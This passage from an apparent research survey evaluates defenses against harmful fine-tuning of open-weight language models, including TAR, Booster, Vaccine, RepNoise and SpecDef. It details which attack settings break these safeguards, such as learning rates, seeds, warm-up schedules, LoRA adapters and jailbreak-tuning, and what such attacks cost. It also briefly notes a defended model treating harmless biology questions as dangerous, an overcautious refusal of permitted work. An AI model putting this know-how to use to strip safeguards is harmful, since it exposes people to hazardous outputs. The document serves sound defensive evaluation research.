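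LoRA and full-parameter attacks work best at different learning rates, which matters when testing either one. In the PATCHER experiments, a rank-32 LoRA attack on the undefended model almost never succeeded at 1e-5, but at 5e-5 it succeeded nearly as often as full-parameter training. An experimenter who compared the methods only at 1e-5 would wrongly conclude that LoRA attacks are harmless, because that rate was too low for LoRA.

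Booster's attack also uses LoRA at 1e-5, one fiftieth of the rate in its own alignment stage, and the small α weakens it further.

### Comparing the methods after tuning each one

A fair comparison gives each method its own best settings. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for those settings separately for every combination of model and attack, using 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. From each search, they kept the most harmful result that did not lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, as Zloczower and colleagues did.

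Averaged over the 21 models, full-parameter attacks reached 0.82 and LoRA attacks 0.81, a much smaller gap than in the PATCHER results at equal learning rates. The choice of training data made more difference. Attacks that trained on harmful examples containing a certain type of jailbreak prompt reached 0.84, while those that trained on harmful examples in several languages reached 0.76.

Without the limit on lost capability, the most harmful full-parameter attack on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may comply with harmful requests but give poor answers, so a comparison that ignores capability could make full-parameter attacks look more dangerous than they are.

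LoRA was also enough to attack much larger models. Hossain and colleagues used 64 harmful examples to bring Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same type of attack. Full-parameter training at these sizes is hard to fit in memory, so an attacker with little hardware is more likely to use LoRA.

The near tie between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning is an average, mostly over models with no special defense. A defense could still block one method and fail against the other.

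### TAR and attacks it did not train against

TAR is the best case for studying this because Tamirisa and colleagues trained it only against full-parameter attacks but tested it against LoRA attacks as well. During training, they simulated six attacks for biosecurity, nine for chemical security and four for cybersecurity. The preprint's test suite has 28 attacks for biosecurity and 24 each for chemical security and cybersecurity, including two LoRA attacks per subject.

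Each LoRA attack has a matching full-parameter attack with the same data, optimizer, batch size, number of steps and learning rate (2e-5 or 4e-5). These pairs isolate the effect of the training method at a given learning rate, but they don't compare the methods at their own best learning rates. If the tenfold rule holds here, LoRA needs a learning rate ten times higher than full-parameter training, so rates that suit the full-parameter attacks are too low for LoRA.

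Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's protection against LoRA adapters varied, which they attribute to the choice of attacks simulated during training. For chemical security, TAR withstood 23 of the 24 attacks, so at least one of the two LoRA attacks failed. For cybersecurity, it withstood 21 of 24, so both LoRA attacks may have succeeded.

A defense that passes a full-parameter test may still fail against LoRA. Full-parameter training can make any change to W that LoRA can, so the best possible full-parameter attack is at least as strong as the best LoRA attack. But real attackers don't search through all possible changes. They follow the gradient from the released weights, and TAR trains the model to keep its loss high along the paths that full-parameter attacks usually take. LoRA follows a different path, where the loss may still fall.

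Tamirisa and colleagues found and fixed a similar gap in an earlier version of TAR, which failed against an attack that trains on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases. After this attack, the model answered 63.9% of the biosecurity questions correctly. When they added a 64-step version of the attack to TAR's training, accuracy after the full 1,000-step attack fell to 24.7%, about the same as random guessing. Average accuracy across all 28 attacks fell from 50.2% to 31.3%.

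They expect that future work could fix TAR's remaining weaknesses in the same way. That seems plausible for any particular adapter. But an attacker can vary the rank, α and choice of layers, and nobody knows in advance whether training against a few adapters would protect against the rest.

The testing of TAR's refusal version has a larger gap, because Tamirisa and colleagues used only full-parameter attacks to train and test it. Its modest improvement over the ordinary chat model is therefore no evidence of how well it would resist LoRA attacks.

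### When the defense is also an adapter

Booster's alignment stage also uses LoRA. The Vaccine and Lisa tests use a separate adapter for each stage, but the Booster paper doesn't state whether Huang and colleagues merged the first adapter into the model's weights before the attack or continued training it.

Suppose they merged it. If W₀ is the pretrained matrix and B₁A₁ is the alignment adapter, the attack then starts from

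W₁ = W₀ + sB₁A₁

and adds a new adapter, sB₂A₂. If the new adapter has the same rank and covers the same layers, it can cancel the first one exactly, with B₂A₂ = −B₁A₁. The attacker would then have the pretrained model back, with all of its alignment gone. Training may never find this solution, but the adapter's rank doesn't rule it out. The low rank is therefore not what makes Booster's default attack mild. The low learning rate, the small α and the short run are more likely reasons.

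If Huang and colleagues kept training the first adapter instead, the test would favor Booster. Booster reduces the harmful gradient only for the weights it trains, which are A₁ and B₁. These gradients are

- for A₁: sB₁ᵀG
- for B₁: sGA₁ᵀ

Both can be close to zero while G is large. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter restricts G along at most 32 input and 32 output directions, or about 1.6% of the matrix's dimensions. An attack that reuses the adapter would train the same weights that Booster prepared.

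A new adapter starts with a random A₂, so its first steps mostly go in other directions. If Huang and colleagues ran the attack this way, Booster's low harmful score is more impressive, because the protection must extend beyond the weights it trained. A full-parameter attack can use every direction, including those Booster never simulated. This is a good reason to test one, but it doesn't prove the attack would succeed. Alignment changes how the whole model processes harmful text, so it could flatten the harmful loss in other directions too.

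A developer who releases a model's weights would have to merge the adapter into them, because an attacker could delete a separate adapter file and recover the pretrained model without any training.

### Vaccine, Lisa and Booster under full-parameter attacks

The original papers on Vaccine, Lisa and Booster report no full-parameter attacks, but the PATCHER paper reports such attacks on Vaccine and Booster. The next table uses its results to compare LoRA with full-parameter fine-tuning. A positive lead means the defended model was safer than the undefended one.

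| Attack | Success rate without a defense | Vaccine's lead | Booster's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, 1e-5 | 51.1% | −13.2 | −3.8 |
| LoRA, rank 32, 1e-5 | 1.3% | −15.2 | 0.9 |
| LoRA, rank 128, 1e-5 | 8.9% | −42.1 | −3.1 |
| Full-parameter, 5e-5 | 79.9% | 11.6 | −2.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32, 5e-5 | 67.5% | −11.2 | 4.8 |
| LoRA, rank 128, 5e-5 | 73.9% | −7.0 | −0.3 |

Booster gains almost nothing under LoRA and has no clear lead under full-parameter training, so full-parameter training can't be the main reason for its weak result. Booster may never have worked well on this model, because the model is much smaller than the Llama2-7B used in the original tests and Booster is sensitive to its settings.

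At a learning rate of 5e-5, a full-parameter attack succeeded less often against Vaccine than a rank-32 LoRA attack did (68.3% compared with 78.7%), whereas the full-parameter attack succeeded more often against the undefended model. This could be another case where a defense does better against full-parameter training. It could also be chance, because Vaccine did worse than no defense at the three other full-parameter learning rates tested in PATCHER.

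Hossain and colleagues also tested Booster, with its default settings, against LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning attacks on three 8-billion-parameter models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness over the malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Booster could still have helped more against one type of attack, but that would be little help on released weights, where the attacker can choose another type. A well-tuned LoRA attack alone raised harmfulness to at least 0.82 on all three models with Booster, so defeating Booster on these models does not require full-parameter training.

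Neither group tested Lisa. The choice between LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning matters less for Lisa because the provider runs the training and can offer customers only LoRA. A provider that wanted to offer full-parameter fine-tuning would have to retune Lisa, because its penalty depends on how far the trained weights have moved. A penalty strength chosen for the LoRA matrices A and B has no obvious equivalent for the full weight matrix W.

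None of these experiments isolates the effect of full-parameter training on a defense that works well under LoRA. Booster's original setup would suit such a test, since Booster leads by 25.4 points there under the default LoRA attack. An experimenter could attack the same Llama2-7B models with full-parameter training, using a learning rate that brings the undefended model to the same 33.7% harmful score as LoRA does. If Booster's lead shrank, the change of method would be the likely cause, because the attack would be no stronger against the undefended model.

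## Attackers who search over settings

Most of the attacks described so far are single runs with settings fixed in advance. Someone with a copy of the weights can instead run many attacks with different settings and keep the most harmful model that still works.

Suppose the attacker runs k trials, and trial i produces a model with harmfulness Hᵢ and general ability Uᵢ. One fixed attack yields H₁. A search yields

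the largest Hᵢ among the trials with Uᵢ ≥ (1 − ε)U₀

where U₀ is the model's ability before the attack and ε is the largest loss of ability that the attacker accepts. More trials can only raise this value, so k belongs in the attacker budget along with the learning rate and the number of steps.

Searching helps most against a defense that works some of the time. If each trial independently succeeds with probability q, at least one of k trials succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k, and the first success takes 1/q trials on average. If a defense withstands four attacks in five, an attacker succeeds within five trials 67% of the time and within ten trials 89% of the time. The defense multiplies the average computing time by about five, so an attack as short as Booster's six-minute default would take about half an hour.

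### Small changes that broke RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested how little searching it takes to break two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. They attacked the models that the defenses' developers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that the developers claimed their defenses could withstand. The RepNoise tests measure harmfulness from 0 to 1. The TAR tests measure accuracy on biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25% and the undefended model scores about 70%.

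| Change | Defense | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five random seeds | RepNoise at 6e-5 and 8e-5 | Harmfulness of 0.08 to 0.13 | Worst run almost as harmful as the undefended model |
| Five random seeds | TAR, three attacks | Two attacks failed, one reached about 45% | Worst run above 60% for all three |
| Standard training software | RepNoise | As above | As harmful as the undefended model, more consistently |
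| Longer warm-up, then a cosine decline | TAR | Attack failed | Attack recovers most of the accuracy, consistently |
| 100 harmless examples | RepNoise | Not tested | Model largely answers harmful questions again |
| Only text that TAR was meant to preserve | TAR | Not tested | Model largely recovers its accuracy |
| Chat format for the questions, no fine-tuning | TAR, first release | About 25% | Above 45% |

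The published figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues saw over five runs, so they were not wrong. But the RepNoise code did not shuffle the attack data and always chose the model's most likely next word, so almost nothing was random. The TAR code enabled shuffling, but a library for training on several GPUs could drop the shuffling or override the seed without warning. A developer who repeated an attack with that code might therefore have seen much less variation than an attacker would.

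The RepNoise code also mistakenly computed the loss on the prompts and the padding (filler tokens that bring short examples up to a common length) as well as on the harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's widely used SFT Trainer, they computed the loss only on the answers. They also sampled the test answers with some randomness, so the new trainer may not explain the whole difference.

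Qi and colleagues examined why some attacks on TAR failed. The attacker's loss jumped in the first few steps, where the gradients were extremely large, and they suspect that these gradients led to oversized updates that damaged the model. The Adam optimizer largely cancels the size of a gradient, so the cause may instead be that the loss is very steep around the released weights and even ordinary steps overshoot. Either way, a gentler start should help the attacker. When Qi and colleagues lengthened the learning-rate warm-up from 30 steps to 100 and followed it with cosine decay, the loss fell smoothly to about zero.

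This result weakens some of the best evidence for TAR, which came from a 1,000-step attack in the preprint. The attack's loss leveled off above 7. Qi and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and number of steps, so the loss may have leveled off because the attack started badly.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can't teach a model biosecurity facts that the data doesn't contain, so a model that regains this knowledge in those tests never lost it. Qi and colleagues conclude that TAR and RepNoise hide harmful information more than they remove it. Changing the question format supports this for TAR's first release, since the model then answered many more questions correctly without any attack. The second release no longer had this weakness, but it responded to harmless biology questions as if they were dangerous.

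Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of RepNoise's test items appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. This overlap could favor either side, because both were trained on those items. Qi and colleagues kept it in their main comparison to stay close to the original setup.

Their last criticism is of averaging results across attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the TAR preprint's biosecurity tests, 20 are variants of the same fine-tuning on one dataset. Only two use LoRA. Both broke the safeguard, so an attacker who had tried all 28 would keep one of the LoRA models. If those two attacks had reached 60% and the other 26 had averaged 29.1%, the overall average would still be 31.3%, the figure Tamirisa and colleagues reported.

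### Whether these failures are corner cases

Huang and colleagues, who developed Booster, have replied that failures like these are "corner" cases. This is partly right for a hosted service. The provider picks the training software, the schedule and the seed, so a customer can't search over them. A failure on one seed in five does damage only when the provider uses such a seed. But a customer who submits the same data several times may get a different seed each time.

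The reply is unconvincing for released weights. The attacker can change the seed simply by running the training again. The SFT Trainer is more typical of what people use than a research group's own code, and a warm-up followed by a cosine decline is an ordinary learning-rate schedule, which Zloczower and colleagues used as their default.

Calling a failure a corner case implies that q, the chance that a trial succeeds, is small. It would have to be very small to protect released weights. At q = 1%, an attacker needs 100 trials on average, which take ten hours at six minutes each.

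Qi and colleagues did not test Booster, however, so their results do not show that a change of seed would defeat it. The evidence against Booster comes from tests at the higher learning rates described earlier and from wider searches over attack settings.

### A search for every model and attack

In TAMPERBENCH, Hossain and colleagues made such a search part of the standard test. Their 21 models come from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and include five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested each model against nine threats:

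- Six attacks train on harmful data. They are full-parameter fine-tuning, LoRA, fine-tuning in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed jailbreak text to every harmful example.
- Two attacks train on harmless book text, one with full-parameter fine-tuning and one with LoRA, to imitate a developer who weakens a model by accident.
- The embedding attack leaves the weights alone and optimizes the numerical input to the model.

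Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, for a total of 8 × 21 × 40 = 6,720 attacks. They used Optuna, a program that picks the next settings based on the results of earlier trials. They did not search over settings for the embedding attack because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

The search covered learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3, between 16 and 1,024 steps, two schedules, three prompt formats and, for LoRA, four ranks. All the fine-tuning attacks used 1,350 examples and a batch size of 16, so a 1,024-step run would pass over the data about 12 times. The published settings also list one epoch, which would stop runs at 85 steps unless the step limit takes precedence, as it does by default in Hugging Face's software.

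The searched settings don't include the random seed or the warm-up length, both of which mattered for TAR. A wider search could therefore find stronger attacks, though widening it doesn't always help. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of a LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples, and the best reached a harmfulness of about 0.63. Adding two more optimizers to the search didn't improve this result, but using 3,000 harmful examples raised it to about 0.7.

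At least one attack on each of the 21 models raised its harmfulness above 0.74 while preserving most of its ability. A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of them. Worst-case harmfulness for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters was between 0.86 and 0.90.

### What the search changed in the ranking of defenses

Hossain and colleagues wrote their own versions of seven defenses and first checked most of them with a simpler test. Two of these checks gave quite different results from the later search over attack settings. One of the defenses, CTRL, rewrites the alignment data into text that the model can predict more easily.

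| Defense | One attack, undefended model | One attack, defended model | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 0.18 (Llama-2-7B) | 0.03 | Average within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B |
| CTRL | 0.58 (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 0.37 | Average of at least 0.70 on the Llama models |

The columns use different models, so the search is not the only difference between them. Still, the attack that brought the undefended model only to 0.18 was far from saturated, as was Booster's original default attack. After the search, models defended with Booster, SDD, CRL (which pushes the embeddings of harmful prompts close together) or RSN-Tune (which retrains only the neurons that respond to harmful questions) were about as harmful as the undefended model.

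The defenses that reduced harmfulness also greatly lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of general ability. CTRL and T-Vaccine, a later variant of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' scores from about 0.4 to less than 0.1. TAR's released model had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 below the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro score was 0.18 before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 0.24 when Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers.

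TAR provides some protection. After malicious attacks, its model refused 38% of harmful requests, while the undefended model refused 10%. Its lead also depends on which evaluator is used. A second evaluator, a small model trained to imitate the first one's scores, gave TAR an average score of 0.41 over the malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76.

The ranking also changed between versions of the paper. In a 2026 workshop abstract, Hossain and colleagues described a defense named Triplet as often the most robust and the best at preserving ability. Triplet appears to be an earlier name for CRL. In the later version, CRL's worst case was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, so it offered practically no protection against a malicious attacker who searches over settings. It did help against accidental damage, with an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 without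 a defense.

Hossain and colleagues also tested two defenses against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 steps and data that was 2% harmful. They tuned the defenses' settings against this attack, and Booster's harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for both defenses on every model they tried, with or without tuning. Booster can therefore be among the best defenses or no better than having no defense, depending on the attacker's budget.

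### How much lost ability to allow

Hossain and colleagues counted only trials that cost the model at most 10% of its starting MMLU-Pro score. The choice of limit can change which attack counts as best. Suppose a search produces three models:

| Hypothetical attack | Harmfulness | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.78 | 6% |
| Full-parameter, moderate learning rate | 0.82 | 17% |
| Full-parameter, high learning rate | 0.90 | 65% |

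LoRA wins with a limit of 10%, the moderate full-parameter attack wins with a limit of 20%, and the attack that wrecks the model wins with no limit. In the real experiments, relaxing the limit from 10% to 20% raised harmfulness scores further, most clearly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the limit let through badly damaged models, such as the Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier.

Measuring the loss relative to the starting score makes it hard to compare models that start at different levels. The undefended model starts at 0.45 and must still score at least 0.405 after an attack, while TAR's model starts at 0.18 and needs only 0.162. An attack that leaves TAR's model at 0.17 therefore counts as a success, and one that leaves the undefended model at 0.40 counts as a failure, even though the undefended model is still far more capable. A fixed minimum score would avoid this problem. A badly damaged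 defended model might fail that minimum before any attack, but this would at least make the damage obvious.

Chance also affects which trials pass. Hossain and colleagues measured ability with 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the standard error is about 2.1 points and the allowed loss is 4.5. For one that scores 18%, the standard error is about 1.6 points and the allowed loss is 1.8. Using the same questions before and after the attack cancels some of this error, but chance could still affect whether a trial counts for TAR's model.

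Hossain and colleagues used Optuna to search for the settings that produced the highest harmfulness, and applied the limit only after the search. If the most compliant models were often broken, many of the 40 trials would have tested settings that the limit later ruled out. The best usable attack may therefore be somewhat stronger than the one they report.

### Scoring the whole training run

A worst-case score doesn't record how long the model resisted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a measure that does. They evaluate the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At step t, safety S(t) is the share of biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, and capability C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is

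TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) C(t) dt

where T is the length of the attack. The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported values are all below 1, so they must include it or an equivalent scaling. Multiplying safety by capability means that a model has to keep both at the same time to score well.

Take three hypothetical models. Models A and B both start with a safety of 0.75, the value for random guessing, and end at 0.30. Model A holds out until step 400, and model B has already fallen to 0.30 by step 100. Both keep a capability of 0.60. Model A's product is 0.45 at the first five evaluations and 0.18 at the last. Joining these points with straight lines gives four intervals with an average of 0.45 and one with an average of 0.315, so

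TRI = (4 × 0.45 + 0.315) / 5 = 0.423

| Model | Safety | Capability | TRI | Lowest safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 until step 400, then falls to 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.423 | 0.30 |
| B | Falls to 0.30 by step 100 | 0.60 | 0.207 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.75 throughout | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.75 |

The worst case is the same for models A and B, but the attacker needs more training to reach it with A, and the TRI captures that difference. The TRI also ranks model C last because C is nearly useless from the start, even though attacks on it never succeed. A developer can't tell from a single number whether a model scored badly because it became dangerous or because it was broken.

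Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking of 11 models has the same difficulty. Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with a TRI of 0.358. The best defended model, trained with latent adversarial training, scored 0.321, and the undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Halving the attack's batch size changed the undefended model's TRI by 0.022, several times the gap between those two. The two models also differ in version, since the defended one is a Llama 3. So the ranking gives no good reason to think that the defense helped.

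An undefended model's score is also a poor measure of resistance, because nobody removed the model's biosecurity knowledge. A generally capable model that knows little about biology can get a high TRI even if the attack hardly changes it.

TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the ranking but 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it answered only 8.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Its average capability, 14.4%, was also lower than guessing would normally give. A model that only lacked knowledge would do about as well as guessing, so the TAR model probably failed to give answers the scoring software could read. Hossain and colleagues saw the same kind of failure in 22% of the TAR model's answers on MMLU-Pro. The TRI counts an unreadable answer to a biosecurity question as safe, even though Qi and colleagues largely restored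 the same TAR model's accuracy by fine-tuning it only on text that TAR was meant to preserve.

Dahlgren and Muhamed tried four attack datasets and found that the models' ranking changed little, which they take as a sign that the TRI measures a property of the model itself. However, all these attacks used full-parameter fine-tuning at a learning rate of 2e-5. Evidence from other learning rates, schedules and adapters suggests that changing these settings could change the ranking.

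The worst case is more relevant for an attacker who searches, because the attacker needs only one successful attack. The same is true within a run. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, but an attacker can save the model at its most harmful point. Experimenters could keep the TRI's information about time by reporting the worst result over all attacks at each number of steps, separately from capability.

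### When the best of many runs overstates the harm

Taking the most harmful of many results has a statistical cost. Every measured score contains some noise, and the highest score is likely to have had luck on its side. If all the trials produce equally harmful models and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of k independent scores exceeds the true value by about

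- 1.2σ for 5 trials
- 1.5σ for 10 trials
- 2.2σ for 40 trials

With 100 test prompts and a true harmful score of 50%, σ is 5 points, so the best of 40 trials would appear about 11 points more harmful than it is. With 1,000 prompts, the excess would be about 3.4 points. These are upper estimates because some settings really are better than others, which leaves fewer trials with a realistic chance of scoring highest, and because experimenters usually give every model the same prompts, which makes the errors partly correlated.

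Best-of-many results are therefore biased against defenses to the extent that runs differ because of measurement noise, but not when the models themselves differ. If two seeds produce different models and one answers harmful questions more readily, the attacker can keep that model. The TAR results from Qi and colleagues reflect a real difference between models, since a rise from near guessing to more than 60% is much too large to come from a lucky set of questions.

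The undefended model needs the same search as the defended one, with the same number of trials and the same range of settings. Otherwise, only the defended model's score includes the gain from searching, and the defense looks worse than it is. Hossain and colleagues meet this condition by giving every model 40 trials per fine-tuning attack.

Searching equally on both models doesn't remove the bias completely, because noise is largest near 50% and shrinks near 100%. Suppose an attack brings the undefended model to 90% and the defended one to 50%, each measured with 100 prompts. The best of 40 trials would overstate the first by up to 6.5 points and the second by up to 10.8, so the measured gap between them would shrink by about 4 points.

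The experimenter can solve this problem by picking the most harmful model with one set of prompts and reporting its score on a separate set. Luck on the first set does not carry over to the second, but real differences between the models do. The ability test also needs a second set of prompts, because a model can pass the limit by luck.

Hossain and colleagues selected each model by its StrongREJECT score and reported that same score. They also applied a second evaluator to the selected models, which guards against the quirks of a single judge, but a model could still have scored high because it happened to suit the prompts. The gap of 0.01 between CRL and the undefended model is therefore not meaningful. The finding that all 21 models can become harmful still holds, because noise of this size could not raise a mostly refusing model's score to 0.74.

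Developers can make the opposite mistake when they tune a defense. If they try 30 versions against one fixed attack and report the least harmful result, they benefit from luck and may have fitted the defense to that attack. In their test of the weaker attacker, Hossain and colleagues addressed this by choosing the best settings for Booster and TAR, then searching for new attacks on the tuned models. Booster's score of 0.07 on Qwen3-8B comes from that second search.

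## What budget a durability claim needs

A durability claim is a claim that a safeguard survives fine-tuning up to a stated attacker budget. How large that budget should be depends on who controls the training. The provider of a hosted service can cap it, but an attacker with released weights is limited only by money, data and patience.

### When the provider runs the training

Hosted services are the best argument for small test budgets. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for this setting. If the provider fixes the learning rate, the number of epochs and the adapter, a customer can't run the stronger attacks described earlier. Most customers also upload harmless data. A test that uses a hundred times more training than the service allows is a poor measure of that service's risk.

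Lisa, which is applied during fine-tuning, makes sense only when the provider runs the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues prefer alignment-stage defenses partly because the provider applies them once, whereas Lisa adds work to every fine-tuning request. But the added work was small in their measurements. Fine-tuning with Lisa took the same 0.10 hours as ordinary fine-tuning and used about 45 GB of GPU memory instead of 40.

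This argument justifies matching the test's training budget to the service, but that budget may not be small. The test should use the largest job the service accepts, and customers can make a job larger by uploading more data. Under Booster's default settings, uploading 10,000 examples instead of 1,000 increases the number of training steps from 2,000 to 20,000. The additional examples can be harmless, since adding only film reviews made the attack stronger in the Booster tests.

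Honest customers need long training runs for tasks such as mathematics, so a cap on run length low enough to keep the harmful score down may be too low for their work. If a service lets customers choose the number of epochs or scale the learning rate, as OpenAI's has, the test also has to cover the highest values the service allows.

A provider can still make a precise claim, for example that a safeguard holds for up to 1,000 examples and 20 epochs of LoRA training at a learning rate of 1e-5. The claim no longer applies if the provider relaxes any of these limits.

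### What a larger attack costs

Once the weights are public, none of these limits apply. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the attack sufficiently burdensome.

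Testing with a longer attack is not very burdensome at the usual test budgets. Booster's default attack takes 0.10 hours, so an attack ten times as long takes one hour and one a hundred times as long takes ten. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the longest published attacks, on models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch for the study. It gives a time of about 17 hours on two GPUs, which could refer to one attack or to all four run on each model. The next table converts these times into dollars at a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour.

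| Training run | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Booster's default attack | 0.1 | $0.30 |
| Ten times as long | 1 | $3 |
| A hundred times as long | 10 | $30 |
| One *Deep Ignorance* attack | 8.5 to 34 | $26 to $102 |
| Training the *Deep Ignorance* model from scratch | about 15,600 | about $47,000 |

These runs used different hardware, so the comparison is rough, but a different GPU price would not change it much. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether collecting the training data would be a serious obstacle.

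The last row suggests a ceiling on the attacker's budget, because an attacker who can train a comparable model from scratch doesn't need the protected one. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes such attackers from its analysis, along with those who could train a new model to imitate the protected one. The ceiling is still about five orders of magnitude above Booster's default attack. Even 1% of the budget for training from scratch would cover more than 1,500 default attacks.

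### The longest attacks so far

O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard that works before alignment begins. They removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data so that the model would never learn the material. Their stronger filter dropped about 8% of the documents. They then fine-tuned the finished models on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed, in two full-parameter runs and two LoRA runs.

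They also compiled the largest attacks from ten earlier studies of hazardous biology knowledge. Four of the ten stopped at 20 steps or fewer. The next table compares their own attack with those from the two studies that used the most examples, and adds two attacks on refusals.

| Attack | Distinct harmful examples | Steps | Harmful exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster's default | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
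| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 | 3,375 | 27,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | up to 54,258 | up to 500 | up to 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | up to 50,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 20 times as many steps as the TAR attacks but only 2.5 times as many exposures, because the TAR attacks used much larger batches. A budget stated only in steps can therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between two attacks.

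The same problem affects a comparison by Casper and colleagues. They write that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas the best defenses hold for only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. One figure counts examples and the other counts steps. At a batch size of 64, an attack of 500 steps processes 32,000 examples, so both figures could describe the same attack. There is still good evidence that defenses do worse under outside testing, since Qi and colleagues broke TAR and RepNoise with attacks no longer than those in the original tests. But the comparison doesn't show how much lower the budget a defense can withstand usually is in outside tests than in the developer's own.

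O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. But all four runs used a learning rate of 2e-5, and the published curves show the average of the four rather than the most successful run.

Rosati and colleagues got a very different result when they attacked a strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. The model took an average of 126 steps to pass 60% on a set of biosecurity questions at a learning rate of 3e-5, but had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at 1e-5.

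The scoring may explain much of this conflict. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other models could answer 32% of the questions from the answer options alone, and they left these out of their main test. The filtered model started at 40.8% in the tests by Rosati and colleagues, close to the 39.9% that O'Brien's group measured on the full set, which suggests that the guessable questions were included. On the remaining questions, the filtered model scores 34.7% before any attack. If fine-tuning taught it only to answer every guessable question, its overall score would be

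0.32 × 100% + 0.68 × 34.7% ≈ 56%

That is most of the way to 60% without any new knowledge of biology. The attack data may also have differed. So the 126-step result doesn't prove that the model regained its missing knowledge, but it shows that a claim of durability to 10,000 steps holds only for a particular attack and test.

Filtering training data also hasn't worked as well for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one of which another group had trained on data without toxic and harmful text. After up to 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. A likely reason is that to answer harmful questions, a model mostly has to learn to comply, which takes few examples, while restoring specialized knowledge takes far more data. The largest budget tested so far therefore supports a durability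 claim about missing knowledge, but there is no comparable result for refusals.

### Whether slowing the attack can work

Most defenses in these tests slow harmful training, so it matters whether a developer could slow it enough. Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, studied this mathematically with colleagues. Their analysis depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

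A simplified example shows why curvature matters. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, u and v, and has its minimum at zero:

loss = ½Lu² + ½v²

Here L is the curvature in the direction of u, and the curvature in the direction of v is 1. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies u by (1 − ηL) and v by (1 − η), where η is the learning rate. If η is above 2/L, the first factor is below −1, so u oscillates with growing swings and training fails. With L = 100, the learning rate must stay below 0.02, and at that limit v takes about 34 steps to halve. Raising L to 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.0002, and v then takes about 3,500 steps to halve. High curvature in one direction therefore slows progress in every other direction.

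Rosati and colleagues built a defense called SpecDef on this principle. It multiplies the largest components of some weight matrices by a constant and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. The loss surface still becomes much steeper. In harmful fine-tuning tests on Llama-3.1-8B, a multiplier of one million made all three runs fail at each of five learning rates. Training either stops working or destroys the model, so SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning.

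Smaller multipliers were much less safe. At a learning rate of 1e-6, the undefended model passed the harmfulness threshold after an average of 293 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000, the runs ended after an average of 33 steps with an average harmfulness of 0.67, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. A steeper loss surface also produces larger gradients, so training at a learning rate that remains stable can make the model harmful in fewer steps. A defense can therefore slow an attack at one learning rate and speed it up at another.

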